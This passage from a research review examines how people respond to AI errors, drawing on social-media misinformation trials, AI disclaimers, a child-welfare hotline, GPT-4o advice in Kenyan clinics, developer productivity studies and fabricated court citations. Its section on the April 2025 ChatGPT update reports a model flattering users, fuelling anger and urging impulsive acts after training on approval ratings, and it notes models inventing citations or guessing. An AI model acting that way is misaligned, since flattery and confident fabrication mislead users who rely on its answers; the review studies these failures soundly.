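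A later study, *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025), recorded behaviour on Twitter, where the researchers advertised a 30-second version of the emotional-language video. They assigned half of a list of 967,640 users to this video and half to one about how children learn. They expected the first group to post and retweet less angry or fearful material and fewer links to unreliable news sites, but found no meaningful change in any of these. In the pilot, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group pointed to an unreliable site.

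But hardly any of the targeted users saw a video. To protect privacy, Twitter showed advertisements to only about 30% of the people on an advertiser's list, without revealing which ones. About a quarter of that 30% watched, so the video reached roughly 7.5% of the users whose tweets the researchers were analysing. This dilutes any effect:

measured effect = share of people reached × effect on those people

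If the video had made viewers share 10% less bad material, the whole group would have shared only 0.75% less. Detecting such a small effect also takes a much larger sample, because the number of people required grows with the square of the dilution.

| Share of the group reached | Measured effect if the true effect is 10% | People needed, compared with reaching everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in a survey | 10% | 1 times |
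| 60%, as in the Twitter prompt trial | 6% | 2.8 times |
| 7.5%, as in the Twitter video trial | 0.75% | 178 times |

Dividing the measured effect by the share of people reached, as one can for the prompt trial, doesn't show whether the video affected those who watched it, because the division also enlarges the uncertainty. If a study found no change, give or take 2%, the effect on the 7.5% who watched could be anywhere from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 27%. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore don't regard their result as evidence that the video has no effect on sharing.

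The choice of users may have been another problem. The researchers say they targeted users who had shared misinformation, but they built their list from followers of accounts that had posted it. Many of these followers may have shared little or none themselves, and in the prompt trials, effects appeared only among people who had recently shared some.

### The choice of time window

The same data give reason for caution about live trials in general, because the results depended on the time window analysed. Roozenbeek and colleagues compared the two groups before and after the campaign began, using several windows. Over the whole period, the groups differed significantly in how much they retweeted content expressing most of the emotions measured. In the 24 hours on either side of the start, the significant differences had no consistent direction. Narrowing the window by a few hours changed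 which differences were significant and sometimes reversed them, and within one hour of the start they almost disappeared.

A second statistical method gave different results again. It showed no effect when the researchers grouped tweets into six-hour blocks. With one-hour blocks and a 72-hour cut-off, it showed small but significant increases in angry and sad retweets among people assigned to the video, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Because so few users had watched the video, the researchers think nearly all of these differences are noise.

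A researcher who chose the time window after seeing the data could have reported either that the video worked or that it backfired. Roozenbeek and colleagues criticise others in the field for choosing windows without saying beforehand how long an effect should last. The Facebook result is open to this criticism because it appears in the first hour but not over three weeks. An hour is a reasonable choice for a prompt that works by directing attention, because attention soon shifts, but another researcher might have chosen a day. The Twitter prompt trial is less open to the criticism because the researchers counted retweets throughout each campaign and registered their analyses in advance for two of the three experiments.

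Surveys largely avoid the problem because there is only one short session to analyse, so a survey and a live trial can disagree without the survey being wrong. Studies using simulated feeds don't settle the matter either. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, found that inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation, whereas Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) called their paper *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*.

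### Warnings on particular posts

Besides showing users general prompts and videos, platforms can attach a warning to a specific post they believe is false. Offer-Westort and colleagues tested two such warnings in Kenya and Nigeria. A fact-check label lowered willingness to share false posts by 0.6 percentage points and a list of related articles raised it by 0.8, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers contrast this with many experiments in which fact-checks reduced belief in false stories. Their result resembles that of Nahar and colleagues, whose warning made AI errors seem less accurate but did not significantly reduce sharing.

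The trial found good evidence that the accuracy prompt had an effect, but no good evidence that its effect was larger than the label's. The researchers estimated a 2.3-point fall for the prompt, and the confidence interval for the label includes a fall of up to 2.8 points, so the label may have worked just as well.

Labels had much larger effects in a study that recorded what people did in their own Twitter feeds. *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media* (Jones, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,424 users who installed a browser extension. The extension replaced about half of each person's feed with posts from a fixed set of 40 false claims about COVID-19 and ten harmless posts about subjects such as sport. Participants thought they were testing a system for recommending tweets. When they liked or retweeted an inserted post, the extension recorded the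 action and stopped it from reaching Twitter.

In the first experiment, 824 people browsed for half an hour. Some saw Twitter's own misinformation label when they started to like, retweet or reply to a post. Others saw the number of people in their network who had seen the post and not shared it, and some saw both.

| What participants saw | Change in sharing of false posts | Change in sharing of harmless posts |
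|---|---|---|
| Misinformation label | −35% | −54% |
| Message about other people | −33% (not significant) | −42% |
| Both | −48% | −28% (not significant) |

"Sharing" here includes likes, which were far more common than retweets. The label alone made people share less of everything without making them more discerning, so a researcher who counted only false posts would have thought it worked. The combination improved discernment. In the later experiments, it worked when the message referred to the person's own network but not when it referred only to Twitter users in general.

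These effects are several times as large as those of the prompts on Facebook and Twitter, but the difference is little evidence of whether the setting was realistic, because participants saw the label every time they were about to share, while a Facebook user saw about one prompt a week. The figures for other people's behaviour were also invented. The extension multiplied the post's real retweet count by ten to get a supposed audience, then claimed that 95% to 99% of that audience had not reacted. A platform could show real figures, but they might be less persuasive for popular posts.

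On a live platform, a label also has to appear before people share the post. Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write for posts on X, often appear after most of the resharing has happened, and many misleading posts never get a note. In experiments, every false post has a label from the start. So even if readers respond to a note exactly as participants respond to a label, notes will prevent much less sharing than the experiments suggest.

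### Disclaimers on AI answers

Chatbot companies can seldom label specific wrong answers, because they would correct any answer they knew was wrong. They mostly rely on general disclaimers, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such disclaimers are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

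In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the standard notice did not change how readily they took its advice. Bo and colleagues had 400 people solve logic problems and estimate quantities in images with advice from a language model. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task, but it generally did not help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have, or after not relying on it when they should have.

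The label had a similar effect on Twitter, where people shared fewer false posts but also fewer harmless ones. This general caution helps most when the AI is often wrong, as it was in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, where a standard warning improved people's answers.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A company could write such descriptions without knowing which individual answers are wrong. It could warn, for example, that its chatbot often gets opening hours or citations wrong.

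All of this evidence comes from tasks that researchers set. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies of how people respond to errors from organisations' AI assistants are rare, and none of the disclaimer experiments in their review randomly showed a notice to some ordinary users of a working assistant and hid it from others. The trials on social networks are the nearest substitute, since accuracy prompts, like disclaimers, are general reminders, but there are reasons to expect a disclaimer to have a smaller effect.

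The Twitter researchers used 50 different videos to keep people from ignoring the prompts, whereas a chatbot's disclaimer usually keeps the same wording and position every day. Prompts also reduced sharing most for headlines that already seemed false. Many participants in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues believed the minor errors, and a reminder to think about accuracy gives such people no reason to change their minds. Blanchard and colleagues add that the company posting the disclaimer often advertises the same product as reliable.

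However, lab experiments may understate the effect of disclaimers. Many participants already use chatbots and have seen the disclaimer hundreds of times, so the control group may still have it in mind. The experiment would then measure only the effect of one more reminder, which could be close to zero even if the disclaimer made people more careful when they first saw it.

A company could test its disclaimer by hiding it from a random group of new users, but the effect would be diluted, as in the video trial. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, people copy right and wrong answers equally often, and the disclaimer makes them copy 10% fewer of the wrong ones. The total number of answers copied would fall by only 0.5%. To see the effect clearly, the company would have to pay experts to identify the wrong answers, then count how often each group copied them. If people without the disclaimer copied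 60% of wrong answers and people with it copied 54%, the company would need about 1,060 wrong answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an error rate of 5%, the experts would have to check more than 40,000 answers to find enough wrong ones for both groups.

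## What happens to AI errors in workplaces and clinics

In a few workplaces, researchers have found out which of an AI system's outputs were wrong and what staff did with them, which allows a rough check on the lab results. In the lab experiments on meals and factual questions, people followed 37% to 83% of wrong answers and rejected about a fifth to a third of right ones. If professionals treat AI output the same way at work, their rates should fall in similar ranges.

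### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether each call needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20, using public records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. When the risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory. Staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

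A fault in the tool's database queries made some records come back as zero, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. Most scores were right or nearly right. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff had to choose whether to rely on a score, as people do with a chatbot's statement, although a wrong number isn't quite the same as a false statement.

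Staff investigated 66% of all the calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake. Scores that were too low seemed to mislead them less. Among calls that showed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When social workers visited cases with scores from 11 to 15, they offered services in more than half of the underscored ones but only 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

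A lab study would have predicted the 57% quite well, but probably not how little the low scores mattered. In airline cockpit research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, for example, pilots relied on automated cues and missed problems that the system had not flagged.

The 57% exaggerates the influence of the wrong labels, because staff would have investigated many of those calls anyway. They investigated about 45% of all calls before they had the tool. The results also don't prove that staff noticed any errors, since someone who ignored the score and judged each call from the conversation and the files would also have appeared to correct it. But staff didn't ignore the tool altogether. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate hardly changed. They seem to have treated the score as one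 piece of evidence among several.

The direction of an error also mattered. Except in the highest band, staff were not much less likely to investigate when a score was too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges whose sentencing recommendations contained human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. A lab study that reports one rate of over-reliance for all errors would not show differences like these.

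### Consultants and a task that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. They worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some developed ideas for a new product, which GPT-4 does well. Others worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4, by making the right answer depend on combining a spreadsheet with interview notes.

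According to *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a set of online notes on the paper, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the product task, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality. On the business case, 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% in one AI group and 70.6% in the other. The AI groups averaged 19 percentage points lower.

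The SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues would have predicted a loss, but a larger one. There, 93% of people with a search engine made the right choice on the hard question, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool. The two results are easier to compare as a share of the people who would have been right without help:

share led astray = (right without AI − right with AI) ÷ right without AI

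This gives about 49% for the shoppers and 22% for the consultants, if the AI corrected nobody who would otherwise have been wrong. The consultants' rate may be lower because of their expertise, or because they received fewer wrong answers. The rates depend partly on how often each chatbot was wrong, since only about half the shoppers received a wrong answer and all of those who did followed it.

Researchers call this a field experiment because the participants were employees of a real firm, but the case was invented and no client was waiting for the answer. The experiment shows how professionals respond to a persuasive wrong answer, though it is closer to a lab study with expert participants than to a record of ordinary work.

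### A chatbot's advice in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence from ordinary work comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its medical records system that sent the notes from a visit, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The model received a professional's notes, so patients did not have to decide which symptoms to tell it about. That decision had caused much of the trouble in the experiment by Bean and colleagues.

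For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had pressed the button. They found hallucinations in 3.4% of the replies. In one, the model took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. In 115 visits (7.8%), the model gave advice that could have harmed the patient, most often by suggesting an unsuitable medicine or failing to consider a serious diagnosis.

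Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of those visits and partly in 42, together 58% of them. They adopted only 22% of the advice that would have made a patient safer. In 362 visits, they kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

A lab study would have predicted fairly accurately how Penda's clinicians responded to the harmful advice, but it would have been badly wrong about the helpful advice, because they did not act on 78% of it.

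Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, and this inaction alone could explain much of their apparent preference for bad advice over good. When the researchers went back over the cases that reviewers had marked as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and leaves her note unchanged, she counts as having followed harmful advice if the model approved the prescription, and as having ignored good advice if the model flagged it as wrong. Inaction can't explain the whole pattern, because the researchers also describe a clinician who prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic after following the model's recommendation.

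In a separate study at Penda, clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its suggestions did not suit local conditions, such as when it recommended a drug they couldn't get. A few obviously unsuitable suggestions may have made them less likely to follow the tool's advice in visits where it was right.

### From a button to alerts

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that checked every visit in the background. It showed a green tick when it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert, but they didn't have to change anything. Within each clinic, Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the new version. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits across the two groups. OpenAI,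 which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

For clinicians without access, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Penda could therefore measure how much the alerts changed what clinicians did by counting the visits that ended with a red alert unresolved.

At first this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts barely acted on them. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and judged them generally good. They then coached clinicians individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help others and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Penda had also fixed delays that sometimes made the alerts arrive too late, so these efforts may not explain the whole drop.

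Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% less common with the tool, which could be chance. Over the next seven weeks, they were 12.7% less common, and diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common. The researchers report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. If that is a 12.7% reduction, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The same calculation for diagnostic errors gives a fall from about 35% to 29%.

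A one-session experiment would at best have resembled the first month. Penda could have used it to learn whether the alerts were clear, but not whether clinicians would still be reading them in April.

The campaign measured whether clinicians followed the alerts, but following them helps only when they are right. Doctors found a significant treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert, 54% of those that ended with a yellow one and 34% of those that ended with a green tick. By their ratings, about a third of the final red alerts and a third of the green ticks were wrong. Some of that reflects disagreement among doctors, since two doctors rating the same visit often differed. No type of error became more common among clinicians with the tool, which counts against the worry a lab researcher would have that a green tick makes people careless.

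Penda's clinicians could also press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, much like the participants in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues. They rated 12.5% of the tool's responses and gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of those. Even in the first two weeks, when approval was lowest, about 87% of ratings were positive, although red alerts had almost no effect in that period. Some of the ratings were for green ticks, which require no action, so they don't prove that clinicians liked advice and then ignored it. Still, a count of likes could have been a misleading measure of the tool's effect. In an anonymous survey, all 36 respondents who had the tool said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial.

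Staff filed seven safety reports about patients of clinicians with the tool. In three of these cases, following the tool's guidance could probably have prevented or reduced harm. One was an infant with low oxygen who died after the tool had repeatedly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician may not have seen the alerts, which did not display reliably in the first weeks. In three other cases, the tool had missed the problem. Its advice did not create a new danger in any of the reported cases.

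### The clinical trial

A later randomised trial ran from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The experts judged 91.8% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all.

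The experts judged that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow an alert were unjustified. At most 82 of those involved neutral or unsafe alerts, so at least 634 involved sound advice, which clinicians presumably ignored or followed only in part. Over-reliance on unsafe advice could explain at most 42 of the unjustified decisions.

At Penda, clinicians disregarded good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. In the 2024 review, they disregarded helpful advice in 362 visits and adopted harmful advice in 67. Lab studies can make over-reliance look like the main danger because wrong answers are common in them.

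Better notes and plans did not clearly make patients healthier. Experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients and 2.0% of other patients, with no significant difference after adjustment. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Michigan Public (2026) describes one alert that worked. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, with the tool checking her work, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Ignoring other alerts may have harmed patients, but a clinician who overlooked such a warning would be unlikely to know about it, let alone tell a reporter.

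### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Njeri may be right about what she would have missed, but people can be badly wrong about how much an AI helps them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

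| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers could predict roughly which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take with AI correlated at .64 with the actual times. But they thought AI had sped them up overall when it had slowed them down. Their own records contradicted this impression, because the measured times were the ones they had reported for each task. One reason for the error may be that nobody did the same task twice, so they had to imagine how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. Some also found working with AI less effortful, and work that feels easier may seem faster.

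The trial tested self-assessment rather than error detection, and someone can overestimate how much time AI saves and still catch every mistake it makes. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most said they had made major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. But the researchers did not mark each suggestion as right or wrong, so these figures can't show how often developers over-relied on the AI. The trial does cast doubt on surveys that ask people how well they work with AI.

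The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, and METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers returning from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025 but considers the data weak evidence of how much. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they expected AI to speed them up, and many now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to interpret. The developers' belief that AI saves them time may therefore have become true, though METR warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

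Company records give some idea of whether faulty code gets through. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but bugs per developer and incidents per proposed code change had grown several times faster than their output. The time colleagues spent reviewing changes had also grown much faster than output, yet more mistakes are apparently getting past them. The totals don't show whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty lines, and the figures come from a vendor and lack a randomly chosen comparison group.

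### Why people at work respond differently

Access to other information helps people catch AI errors, but it isn't enough. Hotline staff had heard the call and could open the correct records, while participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could only follow the links the AI gave them. The consultants also had everything they needed to find the right answer, but many still got it wrong. The form of the output may explain the difference. Hotline staff saw a score, such as 14, which can't replace reading a family's file, while GPT-4 could give consultants a complete argument that made the spreadsheet seem unnecessary. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that an explanation beside each score might have discouraged staff from looking at the original data, although it might also have exposed the fault.

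Time pressure probably works differently in a clinic. Earlier studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure can make people depend more on automated advice, but agreeing is usually the quick option in those studies. At Penda, agreeing often meant asking more questions, ordering a test or rewriting a plan that the clinician had already explained to the patient. During the 2025 rollout, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A busy clinician could save time by ignoring the AI. At the hotline, disagreeing with a mandatory label took more work because it required a supervisor. A lab study in which both answers take one click leaves out this difference in effort, which may matter as much as trust.

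Studies have found that people rely less blindly on automation when they are accountable for a decision, but the effect must depend on what they have to answer for. Penda's clinicians had to answer for unresolved alerts, so they resolved more of them. If the alerts had been poor, the same pressure would have spread the AI's mistakes. Accountability also does not guarantee that people check the AI's output, since courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that an AI had made up.

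Training has a mixed record too. Seven weeks of coaching changed behaviour at Penda, but consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it, whether or not they had received an introduction to prompting. Hotline staff had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The same question applies to any workplace where beginners now learn the job while using AI.

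### More or less over-reliance than in the lab

The closest comparisons come from the cases in which researchers knew both what the AI recommended and whether it was wrong.

| | Wrong output followed | Right output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lab: fat in meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 37% to 52% | 19% to 22% |
| Lab: factual questions (Kim and colleagues) | 68% to 83% | 20% to 33% |
| Hotline: mandatory labels (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | 57% | Under 34% |
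| Clinics: advice in 2024 (Agweyu and colleagues) | 58%, fully or partly | 78% |

On these figures, people at work follow wrong output about as often as people in experiments do. The hotline's low scores suggest less over-reliance than in the lab, and the consultants' smaller loss is weaker evidence of the same. None of the cases shows clearly more over-reliance. The big difference is in the last column, where the clinicians left far more good advice unused than lab participants did.

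The percentages in the middle column may be similar partly by chance, because they measure different things. Hotline staff would have investigated many of the wrongly labelled calls even without the label, and the clinical figure counts clinicians as following advice even when it only approved their own plan. Both make over-reliance at work look higher than it was. The lab figures have the same flaw, because many of Kim and colleagues' participants probably already leaned towards the wrong answer.

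The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Allegheny County was unusually open about a fault that other organisations might have kept quiet, and Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback. Workplaces like these probably handle AI errors better than most. The consultants' task is biased the other way, because the researchers chose it to make GPT-4 fail. There is hardly any systematic evidence from customer service, only disputes that became public. Blanchard and colleagues describe one in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. This case shows that a chatbot's error can reach a customer and cause a dispute, but nobody knows how many customers checked the website first.

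Errors that everyone accepts are also the least likely to be recorded, because somebody has to notice an error before it becomes a complaint or a safety report. Penda's silent version suggests a way to study these errors. An organisation could run its assistant for all staff but hide the output from a random half, have experts judge a random sample of the output from both halves, and compare what the two groups did when the assistant was wrong. The group that never saw the output would show how often staff make the same mistakes on their own.

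## How AI errors are endorsed and passed on outside the lab

An AI error that someone accepts at work can reach a client, a judge or the readers of a scientific paper, but lab studies rarely follow errors that far. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants liked 34% of the badly wrong answers and shared 11%, but only by pressing buttons in a survey. Outside the lab, people seldom press the like button, and many errors spread without anyone pressing a share button.

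### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Many chatbots let users privately rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) measured how often people do this. They sampled 372 software developers at Google who had made more than ten requests to the company's internal coding assistant during nine weeks of spring 2025. The developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant but rated only 0.6% of the turns (about 200).

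Participants in the 2024 experiment liked or disliked about 80% of the answers, more than 100 times the rate among developers. Participants had little else to do with an answer, whereas developers have to interrupt their work to rate one. Penda's clinicians rated 12.5% of their tool's responses, which is between the two rates.

The low rate matters more because the people who react are probably unusual, so their ratings may not be a fair sample of opinion. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of the developers' messages, and it classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also reports that praise is rare in public collections of chats. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because satisfied users often just leave. Yet nearly all the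 ratings from Penda's clinicians were thumbs-up. Typed messages and button ratings can therefore give opposite impressions of how satisfied users are.

Ratings also record what the user thought of an answer, not whether it was right. Nam and colleagues point out that someone may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and users notice 200 of the errors. If they press thumbs-down on 3% of the errors they notice and thumbs-up on 0.5% of the answers they believe, the company receives six thumbs-down and 49 thumbs-up. The thumbs-down identify six of the 500 errors, and one or two of the thumbs-up are for wrong answers that users believed.

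Evidence from a real product is consistent with this and suggests that people approve of being misled until they find out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. Conversations that could have distorted the user's view of reality got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, and many of these users said they regretted it.

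Most of the distortion in those conversations came from flattering agreement, such as confirming that someone was persecuting the user, and outright fabrication was rare. The pattern may be weaker for errors that don't flatter the user, such as a wrong date or dose. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so a user may have liked everything except the false part.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

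Unlike a like in a survey, a like in a real product can change the answers other people get. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses to a prompt, scoring the responses with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

In an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

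In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

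OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of real users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. Those results were misleading because the test measured approval, which was the wrong outcome. Critics of surveys usually ask for more tests like this one, with real users doing real tasks, but a realistic setting doesn't correct for measuring the wrong outcome.

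The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Training on human preferences doesn't always have this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would like them, on 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Picking the response it scored highest out of as many as 32 did not much change how common such behaviour was.

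For factual errors, the greater risk may be that AI models guess. In the 2026 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people were far more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, so training on satisfaction alone would favour making a plausible guess over admitting ignorance.

### Sharing a chat

Sending someone a link to a chat, or a screenshot of it, is the closest real equivalent of the share button in a survey. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links. The researchers found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for the address format each chatbot uses for shared chats.

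Shared chats are longer than ordinary ones, averaging 4.6 turns compared with 1.6 in WildChat, the collection of donated chats. An automatic filter flagged 2.9% of users' messages in shared chats as toxic, about half the rate in WildChat. Yan and colleagues think people mostly share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. Biswas and Lin report that users questioned or disputed 30% of the answers in ShareChat, compared with 25% in WildChat.

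Some people may share a chat because they caught the chatbot in a mistake. In the 2024 experiment, clicks on the share button could not show whether people were passing on an error to laugh at it or passing it on as fact.

ShareChat can't show how often people share errors. It leaves out screenshots, links that the Internet Archive never saved, and the far larger number of chats that nobody shared. The researchers also didn't check which answers were wrong.

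Research on AI answers also seems to lack a comparison like the one Mosleh and colleagues made between survey answers and Twitter counts. Of the 18 studies in the summary table by Blanchard and colleagues, one measured sharing intentions and none recorded whether people shared an AI answer, so none could have tested whether stated willingness to share AI answers predicts real sharing.

Researchers could run a rough test with the existing collections by having experts check a sample of shared answers and a sample of ordinary ones. The two error rates should be related as follows:

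odds that a shared answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share rate for wrong answers ÷ share rate for right ones)

If the ratio of share rates in the 2024 experiment (11% to 15%) held in real life and 5% of all answers were badly wrong, about 3.7% of shared answers would be badly wrong. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take about 4,000 answers from each collection. Even with that many, the people in the two collections used different chatbots for different purposes, which could hide the difference or create a false one.

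People also share chats to settle arguments. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), a study of Community Notes about pictures and videos on X, found that the volunteers who write these corrections often link to replies from Grok, or to shared chats with Grok or ChatGPT, as evidence. An error in such a chat could do more harm than one in a funny screenshot, because readers go to the note to find out what is true.

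### Copying an answer into a court filing

Many AI errors reach other people inside something a person has written. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers relied in a brief on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalised them in 2023. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

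Such filings continued after the publicity. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and AI in Paris, started a database of similar cases in April 2025. It soon held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

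Charlotin's quarterly counts have recently begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth by late November. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". In Britain, though, the barrister Matthew Lee's list of confirmed and suspected cases was still growing quickly, from 76 on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee, 2026) to 100 on 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026).

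A fall in recorded cases doesn't have to mean a fall in errors. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that he generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. If nobody notices an error, or the judge doesn't mention it, it isn't in the database:

recorded cases = errors filed × share that a court notices and mentions

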